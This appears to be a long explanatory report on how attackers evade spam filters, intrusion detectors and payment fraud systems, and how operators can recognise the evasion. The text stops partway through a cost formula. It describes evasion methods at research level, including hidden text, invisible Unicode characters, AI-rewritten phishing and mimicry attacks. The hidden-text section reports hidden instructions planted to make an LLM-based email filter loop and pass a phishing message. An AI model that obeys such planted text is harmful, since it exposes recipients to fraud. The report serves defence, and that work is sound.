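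*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews experiments that gave mixed results, using "poisoning" for evasion as well as for attacks on training data. In one test, Wittel and Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 100 random words, or just 50 common English ones, but neither method worked against CRM114, another filter. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters use heavily. In a second paper from 2005, Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter, but adding words more frequent in genuine mail than in spam did. As in the earlier three-word example, the choice of words mattered more than the number.

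Graham had argued that spammers could not choose innocent words well, since the most innocent are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ for every recipient. *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), a post to a programmers' mailing list, describes a test of that idea. Of the uncommon words that appeared online near Graham-Cumming's email address, around 40% were typical only of genuine mail. A personal vocabulary is therefore partly public, and a filter that serves millions of people has even less personal vocabulary to rely on.

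Graham-Cumming also points out that the trick can work because a naive filter counts an innocent word in a message's favour wherever it appears. The position of the innocent words can therefore reveal the trick. Graham suggested checking whether the suspicious words all occur close together, and whether the surrounding text is grammatical. Language models have made the grammar check nearly useless, but the position check should still work as long as the filler and the sales pitch are about different things.

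### Disguised spelling

Misspelling a suspicious word usually makes spam easier to detect. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848, or odds of about 65 to 1, and "V1agra" a probability of 0.9998, or about 5,000 to 1. The gap was unusually wide because much of Graham's genuine mail was about spam and so mentioned Viagra. But the same effect applies to other disguised words, because legitimate senders almost never use such spellings, which makes each one strong evidence of spam once the filter has seen it a few times. To benefit, a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message.

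Filter designers soon took advantage of this. POPFile, a free mail filter that Graham-Cumming wrote, records signs such as disguised spellings by adding "pseudo-words" to its list of features. It performed poorly against spam at first, but with the pseudo-words and better code for parsing emails, its unmodified naive Bayes classifier reached an accuracy of over 99.8%.

In September 2026, Microsoft described a modern version of the trick in a phishing campaign that offered business loans. The sender split words such as "funding" with invisible characters from a little-used block of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The characters were originally meant for language tags. A recipient sees "funding", but a program that searches for the word finds "fun" and "ding" separated by an invisible character. Machine learning filters can have the same problem, because many first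 split text into familiar fragments, and the extra character changes where the splits fall.

Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, which attackers sometimes write in the same characters. Their first search kept flagging legitimate messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which also use those characters. With the flags excluded, most of the remaining hits came from security products and from researchers testing the technique, so the search had a low and well-understood baseline when the campaign arrived.

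| Date in 2026 | Messages with the invisible characters |
|---|---|
| 8 February | About 21,000 |
| 9 February | More than 1.3 million, mostly from about 150 finance-themed domains |
| 26 February | The peak, at about 2.37 million |
| Late March | Roughly 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| 15 May | End of the high-volume phase, with small numbers continuing into June |

The campaign almost stopped every weekend and resumed at full volume on Monday, as scheduled bulk mailings tend to. An operator comparing each day with the previous one would have seen sharp drift twice a week.

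Another security company, Fortra, had documented the same loan-offer campaign before it used these characters, and the campaign continued after dropping them. The offer stayed the same under a different disguise, but anyone who began watching on 9 February might have mistaken the change for a sudden rise in loan offers. The characters also made the messages conspicuous. Ordinary mail so rarely contains them that Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong warning sign.

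### Hidden text

Spammers can use formatting instructions to hide added words from the reader. This technique dates back to at least 2003, when Graham-Cumming's catalogue of spammers' tricks included an entry called "Invisible Ink".

Barracuda, an email security company, reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million phishing messages with hidden filler text since April. Recipients saw an urgent notice about expiring reward points or gift cards. The email's source code also contained random stories and project notes, full of words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". The attackers concealed this filler in several ways at once because some security tools force hidden text to appear so that they can analyse it.

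Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word link inside a 400-word invisible story. If 4 of the 20 visible words are suspicious, they make up 20% of what the recipient sees but less than 1% of the source. A filter that scores messages by their proportion of suspicious words will therefore score this one far too low. Neutral filler does not affect a naive Bayes filter, so to get past one, the story has to contain words that count as signs of genuine mail. Graham's experience suggests that generic stories would do little against a filter trained on one person's mail, though they may work better against filters shared by many people.

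According to Barracuda, hidden text can also mislead filters built on large language models, which often process an email's source without information about what the recipient can see. Attackers have begun to write instructions for these filters. TechInformed reports that Proofpoint, another email security company, found a fake Gmail password notice with hidden instructions for an AI system. The instructions were meant to keep the system reasoning in a loop before it reached a verdict, which Proofpoint said could let the message through.

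### Mass rewording

Filters can recognise a bulk mailing by its repetition. Once a few people have reported a message, the operator can store a short fingerprint of the text and block every other copy. Rewording each copy defeats the fingerprint and makes the phrases the filter has learned less useful.

The best measurements of how much malicious email is now machine-written come from a joint project of academic researchers and Barracuda. They had hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, but no certain way to tell which ones a language model had written. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's launch, so any of these that a detector flags as machine-written are false alarms. The researchers calibrated three detectors on these older emails and on a varied set of machine-written emails that they generated themselves.

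All three detectors showed a steady rise after the launch. Estimates from the most precise one suggest that in April 2025 language models wrote at least about 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which an attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The researchers also found signs that attackers used language models to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same one. Producing several versions is clearly aimed at filters, but polishing may only be meant to persuade more people.

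Barracuda had already caught all of this mail, so the figures cannot show whether machine writing helps spam get through. Suppose 51% of the caught spam is machine-written. If filters catch 98% of human-written spam but only 90% of machine-written spam, then 85% of the missed spam is machine-written. If filters catch both kinds equally well, 51% of the missed spam is machine-written. Either case would produce the same figure for caught spam. For the same reason, Barracuda's million hidden-text messages show that the trick is popular but not how often it succeeds.

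A little evidence comes from attacks that probably got through. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company, found no two identical phishing messages across hundreds of incidents. Huntress took this as a sign that attackers were using generative AI to personalise messages in bulk, though it did not observe the messages being written.

Personalising phishing emails is also cheap and makes them more effective. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 7,700 participants. Their program searched the web for each participant's email address and had a language model write an email based on what it found. Personalisation cost about $0.03 per email and almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. The gain was similar whether a person or a model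 had written the generic version. Graham had expected rewriting to put spammers out of business, partly because blander messages would attract fewer replies. Here the extra clicks are worth more than the rewriting costs, so a model that treats every change as a cost to the spammer, as Dalvi and colleagues' game does, will underestimate how much rewording to expect.

Messages that look entirely different may still share a sender or a destination. Microsoft (2025) analysed a phishing campaign that had apparently used AI to disguise its code, and argued that such use often leaves new artifacts. It also barely affects signals such as the sending infrastructure and the context of the message, which Microsoft's filter had used to block the campaign. In the loan campaign of 2026, the twenty busiest sender domains on 9 February were all combinations of the same 28 words, such as "capital", "boost"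 and "harbor", and about 98.5% of the campaign's messages had return addresses in the same format. Filter operators can group messages by such features before comparing their wording.

### From one filter against another to kits that test their own mail

Rewording is most useful to spammers who can find out which version gets through. Graham-Cumming demonstrated this at a 2004 spam conference with two attacks on POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message and got no feedback, and only 0.04% of the messages reached the inbox. In the second, he also included a remote image in each message so that he could detect when one had arrived. He used this feedback to train a second naive Bayes filter on the random words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this method had identified a small set of words that would get spam past POPFile.

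Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical. At 10,000 messages per person, a mailing list of a million people would require 10 billion trial messages. Stopping mail programs from loading remote images was also a simple defence.

Newer kits avoid both obstacles by testing messages before the campaign starts. Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a toolkit of that name, sold on underground forums, that combines generative AI with the tools of an email marketing service. According to Hackread, it automatically runs "inbox placement tests" to check whether a message lands in the inbox or the spam folder. A sender who owns the test mailbox can look there directly, so blocking remote images makes no difference. One successful test can serve for a whole campaign. InboxPrime AI, a similar kit that Abnormal AI analysed, automatically varies its templates and imitates how a person sends mail from Gmail.

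*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes TheMailer, a kit that automates the rewriting as well. It tests scam emails against spam filters, has chatbots rewrite the ones that are blocked, and repeats this until they get through. The kit runs on the buyer's own server and costs $6,000, or 0.6 cents per message if the buyer sends a million. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing, so if such kits become common, estimates like the 51% above will be too low.

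An operator can make these tests less informative. If each user's own mail influences their filter, a message reaching the attacker's inbox is weaker evidence that it will reach other users' inboxes. A large provider could also look for new accounts that receive successive variations of the same message and little else. That pattern might appear before the campaign starts, although an attacker can spread the tests over many accounts.

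It is unclear how many criminals use such kits well. Sellers exaggerate what their kits can do, and security companies benefit when threats sound serious. Yet in December 2026, Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) argued that the reality is "much sloppier" than the warnings about AI-assisted criminals suggest. Two months earlier, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) had presented the same company's warning that AI-written phishing evades familiar email signals, along with Proofpoint's product for detecting it.

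Both could be true, since the typical campaign may be careless while a few are very good. Other companies' reports fit Proofpoint's later assessment. Sophos (2026) found that AI adds scale and better language to deceptions that already worked without it, and Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mainly use it to speed up routine tasks such as drafting phishing messages. For someone who runs a filter, the average campaign matters less, because careless spam is the easiest to catch. Even if it makes up most of the volume, the spam that gets through will come disproportionately from the careful minority.

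### Filtering what the recipient sees

The most direct way to counter hidden text is to score the message as it appears on screen. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of a message and extract the words with optical character recognition. This excludes invisible characters and concealed stories, so suspicious words regain their normal weight.

Rendering every message as an image takes far more computing than scanning its source, so a busy operator may have to render only doubtful messages. Mail programs also display the same source differently, so the filter's image may not match what the recipient sees. Rendering also reveals little when the message itself contains little. Graham noticed in 2003 that most of the spam still getting through consisted of a short greeting and a link, with the sales pitch on a website. Graham suggested that filters follow the link and score the page, which Microsoft's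 filter now does for some links. Neither rendering nor following links counters mass rewording, because the recipient sees the new wording too.

Barracuda also recommends comparing the visible message with its source. The filter extracts the text from each and measures how much appears only in the source. In the example of the 400-word story around a 20-word link, the hidden share is 95%. Some hidden text is innocent, such as the line many newsletters include only for the inbox preview. Fifteen such words in a newsletter with 300 visible ones give a hidden share of about 5%. A threshold between 5% and 95% would separate these cases, but attackers can hide less text. The operator can discourage this by scoring the visible text and the full source separately. If the hidden words make a message look much more innocent, the difference is suspicious, however few they are.

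Disguised spelling requires a different step, often called normalisation or robust encoding. Before classifying a message, the filter converts the variants of a word to one form by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters and sometimes correcting misspellings. If "funding" and its disguised versions all become the same input, the classifier cannot treat them differently. However, merging more variants also merges more legitimate words. For instance, a rule that ignores the order of a word's middle letters would undo many scrambled spellings but would also make "form" and "from" identical.

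Cleaning the text also destroys evidence, so the filter should record the disguise before removing it. According to Fawcett, some filters in 2003 already stripped out stray punctuation and false HTML tags and counted them as further signs of spam.

Even perfect normalisation only restores the verdict the plain message would have received. The loan campaign went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service, which told Microsoft that its checks give the same verdict with and without the invisible characters. If that was already true in February, the plain loan offers would also have passed those checks.

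### Checking the sender

Because spammers can now change their wording so easily, operators also rely on who sent a message, which three standards help to establish. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against the domain's published key. DMARC links both checks to the address the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails them. Together they make it hard to forge mail from a bank's exact domain, if the bank has set them up and the receiver enforces them.

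A valid DKIM signature does not show that a domain's owner is honest. Barracuda found that the senders of messages containing hidden text had set up DKIM on the domains they used. Some of these domains were lookalikes of real companies' domains, and others belonged to legitimate websites that the attackers had broken into. A filter that treats a valid signature as evidence of legitimacy will rate these messages as more trustworthy.

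Reputation systems fill part of this gap by tracking how domains, servers and links have behaved. Microsoft reports that its filter flagged over 99% of the loan campaign's messages through layers that did not depend on the invisible characters, including reputation, authentication checks and machine learning models. This is better evidence than a count of caught spam, because Microsoft identified the messages with a separate search and could also count the ones these layers missed. But it is a company's account of its own product, and at the campaign's peak even 1% would have been nearly 24,000 messages a day.

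Attackers avoid a bad reputation by discarding domains before they acquire one, or by using a reputable service's domains and addresses. The loan campaign did both. It rotated through hundreds of disposable domains, and ActiveCampaign's system replaced the links in its messages with links through ActiveCampaign's tracking domains. In two weeks that Microsoft examined, about 92% of the mail came from a single block of network addresses belonging to the marketing service. Blocking those addresses would have stopped most of the campaign, but also the newsletters of the service's legitimate customers.

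## Recognising evasion in intrusion detection

Spam makes up nearly half of all email, but an intrusion detector looks for a handful of attacks among millions of legitimate events. A few disguised attacks barely change the overall traffic, so evasion is hard to notice. Making the detector more sensitive to catch them produces more false alarms than most security teams can investigate.

### What detectors observe

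Network detectors monitor traffic at a point that many machines share, such as an office's link to the internet. Some inspect the contents of each packet, known as the payload. Others use only flow records, which list each connection's addresses, ports, duration and data volume. Flow records take less computing to process and remain useful when encryption hides the payload.

Host detectors run on the machine they protect and can record logins, program starts and system calls (requests from programs to the operating system, for example to open a file). But they may not notice the break-in itself. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that an attacker can often take over a program through a memory flaw without causing any system calls. In such cases, a detector that watches these calls can first detect the attack when the attacker uses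 the program to do harm.

### What an attacker has to imitate

The way a detector makes its decisions determines how good a disguise has to be.

| Type of detector | What it relies on | What the attacker must achieve | Effect of new legitimate behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Patterns from known attacks | Match none of the patterns | Usually small |
| Supervised | Labelled examples of attacks and legitimate activity | Fall on the legitimate side of the learned boundary | Errors of both kinds |
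| Anomaly | Examples of legitimate activity only | Resemble what is normal for this program or network | Many false alarms |

BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), a study for the US Air Force, notes that signature systems rarely detect even slightly modified attacks. Wagner and Soto left these systems out of their study because they considered them so easy to evade. Supervised detectors can generalise from known attacks to similar ones, but they need recent, representative examples, which BAE Systems says are hard to get. Anomaly detectors need no examples of attacks and can in principle catch new ones. To get past one, an attacker has to know what normal activity looks like, not just make the attack different from earlier ones.

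### Twenty attacks in a million events

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 20 of which are attacks. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate catches about 20 attacks and flags about 1,000 legitimate events. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is only about 2%. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, one day's alerts take 85 hours. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%.

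Suppose attackers find a disguise that cuts the detection rate to 50%. The operator could lower the threshold until the detector again catches 99% of attacks, but this might raise the false alarm rate to 1%. The detector would then catch about ten more attacks a day and flag 9,000 more legitimate events, or roughly 900 for each extra attack caught. Precision would fall to 0.2%, and the team would probably stop reading most of the alerts.

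A second source of evidence can do much better. Suppose a host detector confirms 90% of the attacks that the network detector caught but only 1% of its false alarms. That leaves about 18 attacks and 10 false alarms a day. This calculation assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently, but a software update that makes a server's traffic look unusual may well make its logs look unusual too.

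### Mimicking a normal program

Wagner and Soto tested whether an attacker could hide harmful system calls in a sequence that an anomaly detector would accept. They chose pH, a research system, mainly because it was the only one whose source code they could get. In training, pH learns which sequences of six system calls a program normally makes. It then counts unfamiliar sequences and slows the program down as they accumulate.

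The researchers trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on that server. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that pH would miss. The program compared the set of system call sequences that pH accepts with the set that achieves the attacker's aim, allowing any number of irrelevant calls in between. Any sequence in both sets is a mimicry attack, which does harm while looking like normal behaviour.

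The first search found no undetected version of the original attack, because the attack needed three kinds of system call outside the server's normal behaviour, including the one that opens an interactive session for the attacker. Wagner and Soto therefore replaced the session with a fixed action, adding a secret administrator account, which took only eight calls. The search program hid these among more than a hundred harmless calls without producing a single unfamiliar sequence, so no alarm threshold would have caught the modified attack.

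This shows a serious weakness in the detector, but not how often attackers could exploit it. The researchers checked the sequence against the learned profile but never ran it as a live attack. They also tested only one attack on one server program, and assumed that the attacker could roughly predict the profile because similar machines run similar software.

Wagner and Soto recommend that detectors also examine the arguments of each system call and whether the call succeeds. Like most detectors of the time, pH treated opening a shared code library and opening the password file as the same event. Wagner and Soto also advise keeping the profile of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. This leaves attackers fewer ways to evade detection, but makes false alarms more likely whenever the legitimate program changes.

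### Blending into normal traffic

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues studied a similar weakness in network detectors in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). Attackers already had tools that defeated signatures by re-encoding an attack so that each copy looked different, but the copies still did not look like normal traffic. A blending attack also matches the statistics of normal packets.

The target was PAYL, an anomaly detector that learns how often each byte value, or each pair of adjacent values, occurs in packets of a given length. Normal web requests at the time were mostly readable text, while attack code contained many unprintable bytes. Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of recorded web traffic. It then caught every copy of the attack made with an existing disguise tool, even at a threshold where it flagged fewer than one normal packet in 10,000.

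The blended attacks got through. In the simplest version of the experiment, the attacker re-encoded the attack using byte values common in normal traffic, filled the remaining space to correct the proportions, and spread the attack over several packets. The researchers then allowed PAYL more false alarms and counted how many 730-byte packets the attacker needed:

| Share of normal packets that PAYL flags | Packets needed to evade it |
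|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 5 |

A thousandfold increase in false alarms thus forced the attacker to send three more packets. On a network with a million packets a day, that increase would have given the defender almost 100,000 additional alerts. The blended packets were so close to normal that lowering the threshold caught many legitimate packets before it caught the blended ones. Counting pairs of bytes made PAYL only slightly better at detecting the attack, because normal packets also varied more on that measure, so the threshold had to be higher.

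### What limits the disguise

An altered attack still has to work, and this restricts both methods. Wagner and Soto had to give up the interactive session, which many attackers would want. In Fogla and colleagues' attack, some bytes had to stay fixed to trigger the flaw in the target, and each attack needed a decoder to restore the original code. The fixed bytes and the decoder took up space that the attacker could have filled with normal-looking bytes. With packets of only 418 bytes and PAYL set to flag 10% of normal packets, some versions of the attack could not get through.

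Attackers also see only part of the victim's traffic. Fogla and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one machine that communicates with the target, and builds an approximate profile from that traffic. This profile settled after 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs. PAYL scored the blended packets as somewhat more unusual than the profile predicted, but the approximation was still good enough.

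A partial view should handicap an attacker more when a detector compares activity across many machines. An attacker on one computer can observe what that computer normally sends, but may not know how many others contact the same server or when. Fogla and colleagues suggest combining several models that use independent features, so that a disguised attack has to pass most of them at once. They also propose counting pairs of bytes separated by a secret distance, which is chosen at random during training. Their early results were promising, though each additional model requires more computation.

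### When legitimate activity changes

Anomaly detectors work poorly when legitimate activity changes. When a website switches to encrypted connections, its packets change from readable text to bytes that look random, so a profile like PAYL's no longer applies. When staff start working from home, they log in from unfamiliar addresses, and traffic that used to stay inside the office arrives through a remote-access gateway. An intruder with a stolen password can leave many of the same signs as an employee working from home.

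Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, measured the effect of such changes at a company that runs part of China's power grid. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks. For each device, a model called DeepLog learned to predict the next log entry and raised an alert when the actual entry was not among its likely choices. Analysts checked the alerts. The results for three representative devices were:

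| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original model | Week 18, model updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The researchers traced the shift on device B to a large change in the number of users and to the use of a file-transfer service. Device C had received a system update, after which its services started in a different order. Neither change involved an attacker. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, but their statistical test found no significant shift. An operator who relied on that test alone would have missed the increase, although 79 alarms were still manageable.

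Han and colleagues' method compares the model's scores on old and new data, then selects a small set of new entries that best accounts for the difference. An analyst labels these entries before the model learns from them. For one device, labelling about 200 entries took half an hour.

The power-grid trial counted only false alarms, because nobody had a complete list of real anomalies. It therefore cannot show whether the updated models missed more attacks, which can happen when a model reduces false alarms by becoming too tolerant. In another experiment, on labelled logs from a supercomputer, the same method cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. A competing method cut false alarms almost as much, to 1,508, but missed 552 anomalies. These anomalies were system faults rather than intrusions, and the researchers left tests against adaptive attackers for future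 work. An attacker could also exploit frequent updates by using harmless-looking activity to shift the profile gradually.

### Separating change from evasion

Legitimate activity can look suspicious. Han and colleagues also analysed login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where one user's account could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. They treat this as normal behaviour, but an intruder moving between machines with a stolen account could produce a similar increase.

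An analyst can first check whether the change coincides with a recorded event, such as an update, a migration or a new job for the user. An update should affect most machines that received it, and in much the same way, while an intrusion is more likely to affect a few machines that have little else in common. If a new software version might explain the change, the analyst can install it on a clean machine and see whether the same log entries appear. An attacker could still break in during a migration, so the analyst also needs to examine any activity that the recorded event does not explain.

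Evasion usually doesn't cause a large shift in overall traffic. If all 20 attacks in the earlier example changed completely, at most 0.002% of the day's events would look different, while even a modest change in how staff work would affect far more. A successful mimicry attack may not noticeably change the measured features, because it is designed to resemble past data. Most alarms about drift in overall traffic will therefore concern legitimate changes, and a lack of such alarms is weak evidence that no evasion is taking place.

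Missed attacks are a better place to look for evasion. Other sensors and outside organisations reveal some of them, and the analyst can compare each of these with earlier attacks that the detector caught. If the attackers did the same things on the network as before but changed the properties that the detector measures, evasion is a plausible explanation. If they used an unfamiliar technique, the detector may never have covered it.

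### Looking for features that last

To find stable features, Michel and colleagues give each feature a stability score between 0 and 1. They divide the data into time intervals and compare the distribution of the feature's values in each interval with its distribution in the previous interval and at an earlier starting point. The score is the lower of the two results, so that a feature that drifts slowly but steadily is not mistaken for a stable one.

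Some of the candidate features that Michel and colleagues propose describe the pattern of connections instead of individual packets. If each combination of address and port is drawn as a point and each connection as a line, a flood of traffic against one server looks like a star with the victim in the centre. A port scan, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers, begins as small stars that merge into larger structures. Michel and colleagues argue that attackers cannot remove these patterns without giving up their aim, since a scan has to reach many ports.

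Two classifiers, one using standard flow features and the other using stable features, were trained on the first two days of UGR16, a dataset from the summer of 2016, and applied to the following weeks without updates. Performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. In the period when the traffic changed most, the classifier with standard features scored 0.03 and the one with stable features scored 0.32. Averaged over the whole test, the classifier with standard features kept 38% of its initial performance and the one with stable features kept 60%. But the worst score with stable features was 0.07, so that classifier would still have needed retraining.

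More training data did not always help. When the researchers added the full set of connection-pattern features and trained on five days of data instead of two, the average score fell by 0.22. They suggest that these features depend heavily on the training period, which is why they selected features by stability.

A feature can also be stable over time without being resistant to evasion. Two of the highest-scoring features that Michel and colleagues selected were the source port and a header field that requests a type of service. The sender's computer sets both, so an attacker can usually change them easily. The connection patterns are harder to avoid, but the researchers measured them over windows of 5 and 20 minutes, so a patient attacker could try to evade them by scanning more slowly. UGR16 combines real background traffic with attacks that include a replayed recording of a botnet (a network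 of hijacked computers), so the experiment measures only how well features hold up under ordinary change.

### Why learned detectors struggled in operation

By 2010, researchers had published many learned intrusion detectors, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave several reasons. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something entirely new, which anomaly detection requires. Mistakes are unusually harmful, since each false alarm takes an analyst's time and one missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic also varies enormously. An alert may show that an event is unusual without showing what the event means for security, a problem they called the semantic gap. Researchers also had little realistic data for training and testing.

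Much of this account still holds. In *INSOMNIA* (2021), Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues wrote that learned network detectors "have yet to prove their worth" and named concept drift as a core obstacle. Their detector updates continuously, using requested labels for selected events and estimated labels for the rest. They tested it with a framework that respects the order of events in a dataset, and concluded that accounting for drift is vital. Like the UGR16 experiment, such a test can show how a detector's performance changes over time but not how attackers would respond to it. In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (2026), Drago, Lorusso and colleagues again described static training data as increasingly obsolete, with detection accuracy falling as a result.

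The shortage of data also persists. Michel and colleagues, publishing in September 2026, still relied on ten-year-old traffic. They also cite a 2025 evaluation of host-based detectors in which more complex data representations were not associated with better detection. This fits Sommer and Paxson's view that the main difficulty is the problem itself, not a lack of sophisticated algorithms. Researchers have made more progress on the semantic gap. Han and colleagues' method pointed operators to the log entries behind each shift, which helped them trace the false alarms on device C to a system update, but the operators still had to work out that cause themselves.

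Sommer and Paxson were less worried about evasion. They argued that exploiting the details of a learned detector takes considerable time and expertise, while most attackers go after whatever vulnerable systems they can find. They thought it made sense for many organisations to deal with the other problems first. That is still reasonable advice for a team with a thousand false alarms a day, but it depends on each attacker having to do the work of evasion separately. Wagner and Soto's experiment suggests that attackers can copy that work from each other. The attack script they had picked, more or less at random, already included steps to break out of a common form of confinement. They found the same code in scripts for unrelated flaws and suspected that the script's writers had copied it.

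## Recognising evasion in payment fraud detection

Fraudsters can adjust quickly because they usually learn within seconds whether a payment went through, whereas an intruder may never find out whether a detector noticed the break-in. However, each attempted payment leaves a record of the card, amount, time and merchant, so the operator can often see fraudsters adjusting.

### What fraudsters learn from each attempt

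Most payment systems combine fixed rules with a learned model. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Grad*, describe how WeChat Pay, a large Chinese payment platform, does this. It first checks each user against blacklists and fraud rules and immediately blocks any who match. A model then scores the remaining users, and experts examine the riskiest. Many card issuers also have a step between approval and refusal, in which the payer must enter a one-time code or confirm the payment in an app.

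In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) distinguish raw features from aggregated ones. Raw features describe the payment itself, such as its amount or the merchant's country. Aggregated features summarise past activity on the card or the merchant's terminal. Someone with a stolen card number can choose the amount but rarely knows the card's history, so the same $200 payment may pass on one card and fail on another.

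A fraudster whose payment is approved learns that the card works and that similar payments can get through. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the fraudster may have entered a wrong expiry date, reached the card's spending limit or triggered the fraud model. Operators can preserve this ambiguity by giving the same reason for every refusal. Operators also learn less from refusals, because they seldom find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

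Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters cannot test an attack without carrying it out. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can test many versions of an image before submitting one, but every trial payment is a real payment, and a failed one may get the card blocked. On the other hand, a fraudulent payment doesn't have to look convincing to a person, because investigators see only the few payments that the system has already marked as suspicious.

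### Bursts of trial payments

Criminals with a list of stolen or guessed card numbers first need to find out which ones work. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes enumeration, in which a program tries combinations of card numbers, expiry dates and security codes in online shops to find valid ones. The obvious trace is a burst of small payments at one merchant, many of them refused.

Card testers evade detection by spreading their attempts across merchants worldwide and staying below the rate at which each merchant's controls react, according to Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025). If a program spreads 1,000 card tests evenly across 500 shops, each shop receives only two attempts, too few to raise suspicion. The card network handles all 1,000 and might be able to detect that the card numbers are consecutive.

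Theft may come long after a card is tested. Visa analysed card data from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85–93% of the accounts to testing at least 12 months earlier. A monitor that compares this week with last week will not connect the two, so it makes sense to keep a long record of tested cards. Network-wide detection seems to help. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) puts losses tied to enumeration in the second half of 2025 at 16% below those of a year earlier, although Visa blocked 13% more attacks.

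Fraudsters retry payments that have just failed. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examined 2,880 payment histories that included evasion and honest histories resembling it. In one cluster, the median time between a setback and the next adjusted attempt was 4.8 minutes, and 95.6% of these retries were at the same merchant. Outside that cluster, the median was 22.8 hours, and 70.7% were at the same merchant. Speed alone is weak evidence of fraud because honest customers also retry failed payments within minutes. Changes of card, device and network address between attempts at the same purchase are stronger evidence.

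### Amounts just below a limit

If a bank asks for a one-time code on payments of $50 or more, fraudsters have a reason to spend $49. The bank can look for this by counting payments in narrow bands on either side of the limit. Shops also often charge $49.99, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as counts for the same bands before the limit existed.

A general fall in the size of frauds is harder to interpret. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, reports that confirmed fraud cases in Britain rose 11% to 4.06 million in 2025, while losses from payments the account holder had not authorised fell 5% to £703.4 million. It attributes this to criminals targeting more victims for smaller sums, which may be right. But the industry body's figures count only cases in which someone lost money, so the average fraud they record would also shrink if banks became better at stopping large frauds,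 even if fraudsters had changed nothing.

### Imitating an ordinary customer

Some fraudsters avoid rapid retries and instead build up a history of routine payments before misusing an account. *TRIDENT-Seq* calls this account warming. Checking only the last hour of activity will miss it, and checking only monthly totals will miss rapid retries, so an operator needs to check both.

Imitating the holder of a stolen card is harder. In earlier experiments that Lunghi and colleagues review, the attacker installs malware on the victim's device, reads past transactions and generates payments that fit the pattern. This takes far more work than buying a card number. Lunghi and colleagues also cite evidence that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card. A sudden departure from those habits is therefore still a useful sign of a stolen card, but it is much less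 useful for detecting fraud on accounts that fraudsters opened themselves.

### Persuading the account holder to pay

A fraudster can avoid having to imitate the account holder by persuading them to make the payment themselves. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud, and it includes fake investments, purchases that never arrive and romance scams. Payment Expert reports that losses from it rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) traces 66% of this fraud to online contact, which the bank making the payment usually cannot see.

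These payments come from the customer's own device, in the usual place, with the correct password and one-time code. A detector that uses only such features is subject to data nullification, so retraining it will not help. The remaining evidence is the payment's purpose and destination. A first transfer to an unfamiliar account, much larger than usual, deserves attention, although a legitimate payment to a new builder looks the same. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin recommend watching how customers behave while making a payment and combining data from many banks. Both companies sell fraud detection tools, and the foreword gives no figures for how many scams these measures catch or how many legitimate payments they interrupt.

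### FraudFox's decision rule

Butler and colleagues explain in detail how FraudFox, the Amazon system, sets the limit that fraudsters try to stay under. For each order, it has a price v and an estimated probability of fraud s, and must choose between passing the order and sending it to an investigator. (The real system has more options.) The rule depends on four costs:

- m is the profit margin as a share of the price
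- d is the share of the price lost if a fraudulent order passes
- c is the cost of an investigation
- f is the cost of "friction", such as a coupon or lost future business after delaying an honest customer

| Decision | If the order is honest | If the order is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gain vm | Lose vd |
| Investigate | Lose c + f | Lose c |

An order is honest with probability 1 − s, so the expected profits are:

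- Pass: (1 − s)vm − svd
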